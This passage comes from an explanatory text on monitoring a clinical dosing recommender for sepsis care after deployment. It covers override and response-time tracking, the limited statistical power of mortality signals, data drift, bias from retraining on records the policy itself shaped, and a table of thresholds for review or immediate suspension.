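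Hospitals should break down overrides by unit, grade of doctor and type of patient. An overall rate of 30% could combine 10% in one unit with 50% in another, where staff may have noticed a problem or never received training. The software should also log how long the advice stays on the screen before the doctor responds. If the median falls from 40 seconds to three, that suggests doctors have stopped checking the advice.

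Mortality is the most important outcome, but a rise in it takes a long time to detect. A unit with two eligible patients a week and a usual mortality of 30% would need about 680 patients, or six and a half years, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35%. Detecting the same rise in a small group, such as patients with liver disease, would take even longer. To detect harm sooner, the hospital can pool data across many units and watch for events that happen earlier and more often than death, such as very low blood pressure after a recommended reduction in vasopressor, or new fluid in the lungs after a recommended dose of fluid.

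Drift is a change in the data or in the relationship between treatment and outcome. A new laboratory analyser might shift every lactate reading slightly, and this incorrect input would place patients in the wrong state. A new antibiotic might improve survival at every dose, which would make the policy's predictions outdated even though its input is correct. Comparing predicted with observed blood pressure each month, as in silent evaluation, can reveal either kind of drift.

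A policy's own advice can also bring patients into situations that were rare in its training data, as in the earlier example of an escalating vasopressor dose. This concerns Zhao most when a policy departs far from past practice, so such policies need the closest monitoring.

### Retraining on records the system has shaped

A developer may want to retrain the policy on recent records to keep it up to date. Those records reflect the policy's own advice and can make that advice look better than it is.

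Suppose 1,000 patients are in the same recorded state, and the recommended dose works no better for them than any other. Doctors follow the recommendation for 900 of them and override it for the other 100, who look worse at the bedside in ways the record doesn't capture. If 20% of the first group and 40% of the second die, the retraining data will show 80% survival on the recommended dose and 60% on the others. The retrained program will then estimate that following its advice saves 20 lives per 100 patients, and will recommend the same dose with more confidence.

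High adherence also removes the variation in dosing that the first policy learned from. If doctors follow the advice 95% of the time, only 50 of those 1,000 patients receive any other dose. The AI Clinician has 24 alternatives to each recommended dose, so each would be given to about two patients on average. That would be too few for the program to detect that a different dose had become better.

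Developers can reduce these problems by recording what the screen showed, whether the doctor opened it, which dose the doctor had planned and why they overrode the advice. Where the policy scores two doses almost equally and a clinical panel considers both acceptable, the software could also choose between them at random, with ethical approval. The two doses could then be compared without confounding, and with little expected harm to patients. If retraining changed the advice substantially, the policy would need a new trial as well as another silent evaluation.

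### Triggers for suspension

A hospital that checks 20 unrelated measures every month at the 5% level should expect, on average, one false alarm a month. It should therefore review statistical signals before acting on them, but switch off the display immediately if there is direct evidence of danger. The limits in this example are illustrative.

| Measure | Start a review | Suspend at once |
|---|---|---|
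| Data | An essential input is missing or late for more than 5% of a day's recommendations | The software shows a dose for the wrong patient, drug or unit of measurement |
| Advice | The share of recommendations for a vasopressor moves more than 10 percentage points from its level in the trial | The screen displays a dose above the hard limit |
| Response | Overrides double in one unit, or the median response time falls below five seconds | Two doctors independently report the same dangerous pattern |
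| Outcomes | Deaths or very low pressures in one unit or patient group pass a limit set in advance | A patient comes to serious harm after a doctor follows the advice, and the software may have contributed |
| Changes | The hospital adopts a new guideline, pump or laboratory system | An unapproved version of the policy is running |

After a review, Zhao's options are to return to an earlier version or to repeat the prospective evaluation. Returning to an earlier version would not help if usual care now outperforms the policy. For example, if the VASSPR trial showed that starting vasopressin earlier saves lives, hospitals would change their practice, and a recommender that had beaten the old practice might not improve on the new one. The hospital would then have to run a new comparison or retire the system.
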